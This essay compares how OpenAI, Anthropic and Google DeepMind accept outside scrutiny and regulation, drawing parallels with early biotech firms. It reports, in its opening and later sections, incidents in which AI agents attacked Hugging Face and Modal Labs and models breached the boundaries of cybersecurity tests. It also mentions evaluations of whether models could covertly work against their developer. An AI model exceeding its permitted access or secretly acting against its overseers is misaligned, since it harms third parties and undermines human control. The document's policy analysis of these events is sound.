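OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's August technical report says the company realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public the next day. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names a second victim, Modal Labs.

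OpenAI admitted what it had found within a day, which is fast for such an embarrassing accident. But the victim had already gone public, and OpenAI could not disclose its role until it recognised its own agents, a week after the attack ended. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described two more incidents, both spotted by testing partners, in which models had gone beyond the boundaries of outside cybersecurity tests.

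On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models. According to Anadolu Agency, the misconfigured tests behind them dated back to April, so the earliest breach may have been about three months old. Anthropic looks much slower to disclose than OpenAI, although a fair comparison would count from when each company noticed the problem. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when every lab had a reason to check its own records. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

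Outside groups also looked into the incidents involving both companies. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, and by October it was examining Anthropic's incidents too, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

These disclosures depended heavily on goodwill. When asked in September about a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said, "Right now we don't have one," and added that OpenAI was not alone (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). OpenAI said it was working on such a policy. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

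### Who gets to look inside

Governments were among the first outsiders to test the labs' models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic had already let Britain's institute test a model before release. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works with Google DeepMind, and all of these arrangements are voluntary.

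An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a federal review of frontier models, which is also voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. The White House kept the framework for these reviews confidential, and in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to publish it. Government reviewers may learn a great deal, but without seeing the framework, the public cannot judge whether they are looking for the right things.

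METR got unusually deep access to AI companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they monitored AI internally. Each company could decide which of its non-public details METR published, but METR says none had editorial control over the report.

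This exercise is Google's best evidence of openness to inspection, though three competitors also took part. METR's list of its own work includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic between October 2025 and early November 2026, three of OpenAI and none of Google alone. The list leaves out the Hugging Face investigation. It is a rough measure, since Google may have used other evaluators.

### The evaluators pledged in September

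On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab with "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, examine how it trained its models and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else and asked governments to require it of the other labs. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

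Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose independence was doubtful because Anthropic would pay it directly and already ran a joint business group with it. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should do this job while having other significant business with the lab.

Its arrangement with METR is much better. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the terms, which TechCrunch reported in October:

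- Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.
- Anthropic gave up the right to block publication. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.
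- METR can say publicly what kind of thing it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

No other evaluator has this much freedom. Groups in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Redactions can also remove a lot, as they did from METR's autumn report on the pace of Anthropic's research.

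OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; it can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
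| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These groups are capable, and OpenAI gave them source code, training data and unreleased models that outsiders seldom see. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Still, Zvi is right that this falls short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, and the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack. None of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the job Amodei had put first.

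In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but evaluators who depend on frank conversations will learn less if employees fear being fired for talking to them.

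### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

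The accord commits Google and other companies to some outside auditing, which Amodei could not have achieved by his own example. But it is not legally enforceable, and the companies still control much of what auditors see and what reaches the public. The accord may also have lowered the standard at OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its four agreements, it presented them as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention the stronger promise Altman had made about two months earlier.

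### State laws, from SB 1047 to audits

The labs' support for binding rules is easiest to judge by their responses to specific bills, such as California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that such rules should be federal. Google also opposed it.

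Anthropic took a middle position and asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to penalise a developer before its model had caused harm. SC Media says they were meant to ease fears that the bill would stifle innovation. After Wiener had accepted many of them, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this. This was lukewarm support from a company founded on worry about catastrophe, and it came only after the bill had been softened. Newsom vetoed the bill.

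Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed it about three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed certain federal or European arrangements. SB 53 mostly required companies to publish things Anthropic already published, so it required little change from Anthropic, though the company did give up the freedom to stop publishing them.

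New York's RAISE Act is similar, and will take effect on 1 January 2027. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Alex Bores, the state assembly member who wrote the act, faced fierce opposition from the tech industry while it was pending. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower version in December 2025. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were both speaking well of it, while asking for a federal law.

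In Europe, the labs' positions were closer together. In 2025, all three signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Google signed while warning that the Act might slow AI development in Europe. Signing shows that the labs were willing to cooperate with the Act, which would have applied to them anyway.

By 2026 the debate in several American states had moved on to compulsory audits, in which an auditor with legal powers does not need the company to agree to the scope. Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat audit proposals in states including Massachusetts. He had reason to be hostile, because a group funded by OpenAI's president had spent heavily against him. But if he is right, OpenAI was resisting state requirements for audits that it would promise at the White House to undergo voluntarily.

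### One federal rulebook

The labs differ more clearly over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, than over any single bill. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) summarises OpenAI's position as supporting only federal regulation, whereas Anthropic supports the laws in California and New York.

The case for a single rulebook is partly about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. The group also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this depends on its own assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI. The bill count is better evidence that so many state bills are a nuisance, though most of them have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

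Congress has not passed a federal law to replace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considered too burdensome and said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). A company that asks only for federal rules is therefore in effect asking for no rules until Congress passes some.

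That criticism loses force if Congress offers a serious law in exchange. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would freeze state laws on building AI for three years. In return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. These rules would be much stricter than SB 53 or the White House accord, although the audit duty would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

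Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In November Trahan proposed turning its pre-emption clause into a floor, which would override only state rules weaker than the federal ones. If federal law required an audit every year and California required one every six months, California could keep its rule under a floor, but ordinary pre-emption would override it.

A federal floor would leave the strictest states free to go further. That is consistent with Anthropic's position, since Amodei opposes broad pre-emption, according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. It fits poorly with OpenAI's federal-only position. If OpenAI supported Trahan's version anyway, that would be good evidence that it wanted a strong law more than a single national one.

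### Money in the 2026 elections

A company's leaders can support regulation in general without giving anything up, but their donations can show which rules they want. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterm elections.

Leading the Future, the largest of these groups, is a super PAC network, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but cannot give directly to candidates. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, an investor in OpenAI, gave a combined $50 million, according to federal records Reuters consulted. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and it was spending in at least 48 congressional races.

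The Brockmans gave $25 million to a group working against candidates who wanted stricter rules. OpenAI says they gave it in a personal capacity, which is formally true, and Brockman has said that being pro-AI does not mean being against regulation. But he is OpenAI's president, he signed the White House accord on its behalf, and OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group. The Brockmans later backed out of a promise to give another $25 million, according to a *New York Times* report that Reuters cites.

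On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February. Pigman (2026) calls it a super PAC in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes it as a nonprofit associated with the Public First super PAC network and says Anthropic prohibited spending the money on elections. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic's condition makes its gift less like campaign spending, but money for a group's other work can free up funds for elections.

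The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who lost in June. The result doesn't prove that the money caused his loss, and he told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Other politicians could still conclude that writing an AI safety law attracts expensive opposition.

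The networks then became cautious. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The group had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. One watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Public First is not fully transparent either, since its side has taken millions of dollars from undisclosed donors.

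Google's parent, Alphabet, has a corporate political committee that gives to both parties, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Such giving is ordinary corporate politics and is weak evidence of what Google thinks of AI regulation.

### Decisions that cost the labs money

The fourth test of openness is whether a company complies with outsiders' decisions that cost it money. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos were costly, but the companies made those decisions themselves.

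Of the three labs, OpenAI comes closest to being open to outside rules. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware objected to its restructuring, it kept the nonprofit in control and accepted safety conditions. But it yielded to officials who could have sued it, much as Genetics Institute yielded when Somerville refused it a building permit.

In Anthropic's best-known clash with a public authority, the government wanted the company to remove limits on its models. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and sued over the sanctions that followed. Its refusal was consistent with openness to safety rules, and a company can respect the law while challenging an official decision in court. But the dispute does show that Anthropic accepts outside authority selectively, as any company with firm principles would. Google accepted the Pentagon's terms and gained business as a result.

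### Do warnings bring regulation?

Founders who warn of a danger make it harder for governments to ignore, which is the best thing to say for them. When a chief executive says his own product could cause a catastrophe, opponents of regulation cannot easily dismiss the idea as the fantasy of people who don't understand the technology.

According to Axios, Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities pushed the Trump administration, which had favoured light regulation, into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. An executive order on reviewing models followed in June. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build better AI, a danger the labs themselves have described at length.

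More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have also called for outside rules. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. It said that no lab could risk slowing down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

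But the warnings have so far produced mostly voluntary schemes at the federal level. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered calls for restraint by saying the United States could not pause because China would not. Sledge attributes the voter backlash against the industry in November largely to data centres and jobs. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Fear of catastrophe probably played a smaller part than the founders might want to believe.

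Accidents may have done more than warnings to change minds. Amodei had been writing about AI risk for a decade, but he named the Hugging Face attack as one of two things that convinced him the industry had to slow down. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". If executives who had worried about AI for years needed an incident to persuade them, lawmakers probably did too.

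### Trust in place of rules

A less generous reading is that the founders' worry serves to show that they understand the danger, and so the public should trust them to manage it, with some help from evaluators they have chosen. CNBC reports that critics compare this to asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", so voluntary promises seem to help him justify leaving the companies alone.

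Anthropic has a good claim to be open to outside rules, because it has asked for law as well as trust. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without people), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had already begun to do some of these things voluntarily. A company can use such arrangements to work out what a law should require, as Cambridge used NIH's rules in writing its ordinance.

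OpenAI has also called for mandatory federal rules, but its record is weaker. It opposed a strong state law while asking for a national one, and its president funded a group that worked against stricter regulation. The evaluators' agreements show why it matters whether a lab is bound by rules or only trusted. Altman's promise was scaled back within about two months, and nobody could make him keep the original version.

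### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that regulation protects large companies from competition, because they can afford the lawyers that complicated state rules require and start-ups can't.

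In principle, a fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If a set of rules cost any company $10 million a year to follow, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half its revenue on compliance. For Anthropic, which took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, the same cost would be about 0.03 percent of that sum.

But the bills in dispute mostly exempt start-ups. The June draft applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, for which the same $10 million would be at most 2 percent of revenue. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such rules could still deter a medium-sized company from building frontier models, but such a company would already need billions of dollars for chips, so legal fees would not be what stopped it.

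The theory also fails to predict which companies want which rules. OpenAI opposes a patchwork of state laws, but if a patchwork helps incumbents, it should want one as much as Anthropic does. And a company trying to capture its regulators would not normally start a dispute with the Pentagon.

A more serious version of the charge concerns the pace of AI development. Amodei wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would appeal to any company, but especially to a leader. If Anthropic is ahead and everyone has to slow down, its competitors will find it harder to catch up. A limit on pace could still be good policy, since a rule that helps the company proposing it can also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But while lawmakers should consider the leading lab's evidence about the danger, they should get independent advice on how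 the limit should work rather than let the lab decide.

There is already some evidence of labs shaping proposals to suit themselves. Anthropic got SB 1047 softened before giving it qualified support. Altman said OpenAI had helped write the employees' letter, a petition that looked like pressure on the companies. This doesn't make the proposals bad, since companies know things that legislators need to know. The biologists who wrote the NIH Guidelines also had an interest in the outcome.

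### Do they want rules only for their rivals?

Chip export controls best fit the suspicion that AI labs support rules that weaken their competitors. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China, and these controls restrict Chinese labs and American chip makers but not Anthropic. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he could sincerely believe this while Anthropic also benefits from weaker competition.

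California's SB 53 binds Anthropic as much as OpenAI. Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators before any law required it. The federal law OpenAI prefers would also bind OpenAI if Congress passed it.

The labs accept disclosure more readily than restraint. Anthropic will let evaluators in on its own, but says a general slowdown has to include its rivals. OpenAI's leaders take much the same view. This is reasonable if stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful company, but a company that just wanted to keep going would sign the same letters, so the letters don't show which motive a lab has. Better evidence would be a lab's support for a rule that held back its own best model first, while a competitor's weaker one stayed on sale.

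### The four tests side by side

OpenAI and Anthropic have told the public more about their accidents than the biotech firms did, and they have intervened much more in the making of rules. Biogen, however, accepted controls that a city could enforce, a stronger commitment than any lab made by signing the White House accord.

| Test | Genentech and Biogen | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
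| Disclosure | Genentech sent some plans to NIH in confidence; private firms had no duty under the Guidelines to report accidents | Shared non-public evidence with METR and approved which facts it could publish | Disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it to its agents | Disclosed three breaches in July from tests dating back to April |
| Outside inspection | NIH's committee read Genentech's plans; Biogen accepted auditing in Cambridge | Voluntary testing by government and METR | Four assessments with agreed scopes, short of Altman's pledge | Near-employee access for METR, with some redactions |
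| Support for binding rules | Biogen accepted a city law; Genentech's position is less clear | Opposed SB 1047; signed the EU code | Opposed SB 1047; wants federal rules only | Gave SB 1047 qualified support after changes; endorsed SB 53; opposes broad pre-emption |
| Acceptance of costly decisions | Biogen accepted delay and extra controls; neither had to give up a product | No clear test | Kept nonprofit control after two attorneys general intervened | No clear test on safety; challenged the Pentagon's sanctions in court |

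## Does founding motive or competition explain what companies do?

Anthropic may have given METR unusual access because its founders feared a catastrophe, or because it was far enough ahead of its competitors that doing so would not hurt it commercially. Biogen may have accepted extra controls in Cambridge out of a sense of responsibility, or because it wanted a laboratory there. A company's actions alone rarely show why it took them. Theories of how organisations behave can help, because they differ on what happens to a founding purpose once it starts to cost the company money.

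### What a company keeps from its founding

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations take on features typical of their surroundings when they start. According to *Imprinting*, an entry in *The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management*, he thought the resources available at that time shape a firm. Considerable historical evidence supports him, since organisations from the same period and region tend to be unusually alike. Later researchers have argued that founders also have an influence, which can last for decades.

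Stinchcombe's version does not depend on anyone's motive. It would attribute the likeness between Genentech and Biogen to the conditions of the late 1970s, when professors had the knowledge, venture capitalists had the money and the NIH set the norms. A founder who wanted to get rich and one who wanted to cure diseases might have built much the same company. But if founders have a lasting influence on their companies, the three AI labs should differ from competitors whose founders were not worried about AI.

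At the AI labs, legal structures have lasted longer than promises that were expensive to keep. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still appoints its board more than ten years later. OpenAI's cap on investors' profits lasted about six years, and Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half. This fits the theory of imprinting only loosely, because a supporter can say that whatever survived was the imprint.

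### How a purpose gives way to revenue

Mission drift is a particular danger for hybrid organisations, which pursue a social purpose and also have to make money. Battilana and Dorado (2010), cited in *Cultural Spawning*, studied such hybrids in commercial microfinance, which makes small loans to poor people.

Suppose a lender set up to serve the poor spends $50 arranging any loan and earns 20 percent interest. It loses $30 on a loan of $100 but makes $150 on a loan of $1,000. It can raise its profits by making larger loans to slightly richer people every year, without ever deciding to abandon the poor. An AI lab has a similar problem, because its accounts show its revenue every quarter but never show a catastrophe it prevented.

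A company can drift from its founding purpose without any competitors if its funders want a return. Drift therefore explains Google's refusal to give DeepMind independence better than competition does, because the refusal came before ChatGPT. It explains less about OpenAI's clause on careless rivals or Anthropic's weaker pause pledge, because both policies refer to what competitors do.

### A mathematical model of the race

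*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

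Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has n teams, none of which knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They settle on a safety level as follows:

1. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
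2. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team. The rival's AI would have been just as likely to succeed, but the team values that success less.
3. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n.
4. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

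The formulas for all three of the paper's information cases give these risks of disaster when μ is 1, so that the most capable team could lead the least capable by as much as a team gains from dropping every precaution:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
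| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The pattern in these percentages matters for founding motives, though the percentages are not forecasts. OpenAI's founders feared both a catastrophe and Hassabis controlling AGI, and these fears have opposite effects in the model. Greater fear of disaster in effect lowers a team's e, because a rival's success looks better by comparison, while fear of a particular rival raises e and leads the team to take more risks to beat it. Founding a lab out of worry can therefore make the race more dangerous if much of the worry is about who wins.

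When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. If it leads the runner-up by Δ, it can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If the leader were any more cautious, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, and at an enmity of 0.5 it allows 0.6. Anthropic's decision to make a pause depend on its lead follows similar logic.

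The model also complicates the case for disclosure, because in it, risk is always lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. But the harm comes from information about capability. An inspector who verified precautions would provide a different kind of information, which might help teams trust an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. OpenAI promised roughly this in its Charter when it said it would stop competing with a careful rival.

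Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified a great deal. Their model assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, that there is one race with one winner, and that precautions only slow a team down. In practice, precautions sometimes help sales. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*.

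### Two labs, with invented numbers

A smaller example separates concern about harm from beliefs about harm. It is an illustration only, with payoffs chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Labs A and B each decide whether to hold back or race, and earn these commercial payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

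Each lab that races also adds 2 units of expected harm to the world. A lab subtracts the total harm, multiplied by its concern, w, from its payoff. A lab with a w of 0 cares only about money.

- If B holds back, A gets 5 by holding back and 8 − 2w by racing. Holding back is better if w is more than 1.5.
- If B races, A gets 1 − 2w by holding back and 4 − 4w by racing. Holding back is again better if w is more than 1.5.

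Racing earns A 3 extra units whatever B does, but A counts the harm it causes as a loss of 2w. If neither lab cares about the harm, both will race and get 4 each, although they would have got 5 each by holding back. Both will hold back if each has a w of 2, because the harm then counts for 4 units, more than the 3 gained by racing.

If A comes to believe that its own racing adds only 1 unit of harm, it subtracts w from its payoff for that harm instead of 2w, and the threshold rises to 3. At a w of 2, A now races, because the 3 units it gains outweigh the 2 it expects to lose. A is as concerned as before and has changed only its belief about the harm. If B reasons the same way and both are wrong, each lab gets 4 − 2 × 4 = −4 by its own values instead of 5.

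The argument for taking part can supply such a belief. A lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals, or that someone else would take its place, will conclude that its own racing adds little harm. It may be right, and racing is then the correct choice by its own values. But an outsider who sees it race can't tell how much it cares about harm. A lab with a w of 1 that expects to add 2 units of harm gives that harm the same total weight as a lab with a w of 2 that expects to add 1, so the two will act the same way even though the second cares twice as much.

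This makes it hard to infer motives from conduct. Sincere founders also need somebody else to check their estimate of the harm, because they have an incentive of 3 units to underestimate it.

A small change to the payoffs explains why labs ask for a coordinated slowdown. Suppose a lab left behind by a racing rival gets −2 instead of 1, perhaps because it loses its staff and investors. Racing against a rival that races now gains 6 units, so the threshold in that case rises to 3, while the threshold against a rival that holds back stays at 1.5. A lab with a w of 2 is concerned enough to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, but it will race if it expects its rival to race. The labs' pause policies are conditional in much the same way.

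Regulation can make concern unnecessary, since a penalty of more than 3 units for racing would make even a lab with a w of 0 hold back. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI companies prevented such rules by stalling regulation for years. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios. If he is right, competition is partly a result of the companies' own conduct. The charge fits Anthropic less well than some others, since it eventually supported several state laws.

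### Meta and xAI as a check

The founders of all three labs talked about catastrophe, so comparing the labs with each other can't show whether that made a difference. Meta and xAI are useful comparisons because they compete for the same researchers, chips and customers. Meta grew out of a social network and wasn't founded out of worry about AI, while Musk founded xAI after years of warning about it.

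The latest ratings of company conduct come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using the American scale on which an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The grades for these five were:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
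| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

(The index gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.)

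Meta's position below the three labs fits the view that founding motives explain what companies do, but xAI's position does not. Despite Musk's warnings, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, which shows that a founder's fear is not enough to make a company careful.

How a company was founded also can't explain quick changes, because its origins stay the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and more testing.

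Competition can't by itself explain why the five companies' grades run from C+ to F, since all of them face it. It better explains what they have in common. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, despite their different founders, owners and legal forms. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board", which is consistent with a race to the bottom.

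Still, companies do not all face the same competitive pressure. In the version of the race model where each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose lower safety levels because they have little chance of winning otherwise. Meta and xAI were trailing the three leaders, so the model could explain their low grades without any difference in motive. The three leaders could also afford larger safety teams. The ratings therefore fit the theory that motive matters, but a company's position in the race could explain them almost as well.

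### How far to trust the ratings

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades leave out the attack on Hugging Face, the training pauses that followed and the agreements with outside evaluators. The grades also depend mostly on what companies choose to publish, which the institute could not independently verify. A secretive company with good practices would score badly. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, which may have contributed to its fall.

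The institute also campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, so it is not neutral about the industry. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which a company trying to build superintelligence is unlikely to do. An outside panel did the grading, but the institute chose both the panel and the indicators. Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the framework did not suit developers of models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

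*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower method, scoring twelve companies' written frameworks against 65 criteria adapted mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent.

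The gap between 18 and 51 percent suggests that competition doesn't explain everything. Most companies left out measures that at least one competitor had already adopted. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best practices added up to 75 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, for example. Hiring an auditor slows a company far less than delaying a model does, so fear of falling behind is a poor excuse for not having one. However, the scores cover only written commitments, and a company can break a good policy or behave better than a vague one requires.

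The newest rating, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), instead tests whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It concentrates on harms that nearly everyone condemns. This may help a business choose a model, but a company whose model refuses every bomb-making question could still be unwilling ever to delay a launch.

### Drugs needed approval before sale

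Genentech and the AI labs differed in much more than their founders' motives. An American drug company has to convince the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. About ten years after Asilomar, the National Academies reported that approval typically took six to eight years and cost tens of millions of dollars. The FDA treated every drug made with recombinant DNA as new, even if it was identical to one already on sale, because engineered bacteria might leave unexpected contaminants in it.

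The FDA approved Lilly's human insulin about four years after bacteria first produced it, which was unusually quick. But neither Lilly nor Genentech could have reached patients sooner by skipping clinical trials, because the FDA required them. In terms of the two-lab example, this requirement removed most of the 3 units that a company could gain by racing. A drug company's product went through years of testing even if its founders were not especially careful.

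This explanation works for the firms' products but not for their laboratory work. People feared that an engineered organism might escape during the experiments that produced insulin, and the FDA examined the insulin only long after those experiments. The race to make insulin showed that scientists would cut corners in the laboratory. FDA approval also did not cover everything the firms planned, since the ethanol Biogen planned to make would not have been a drug.

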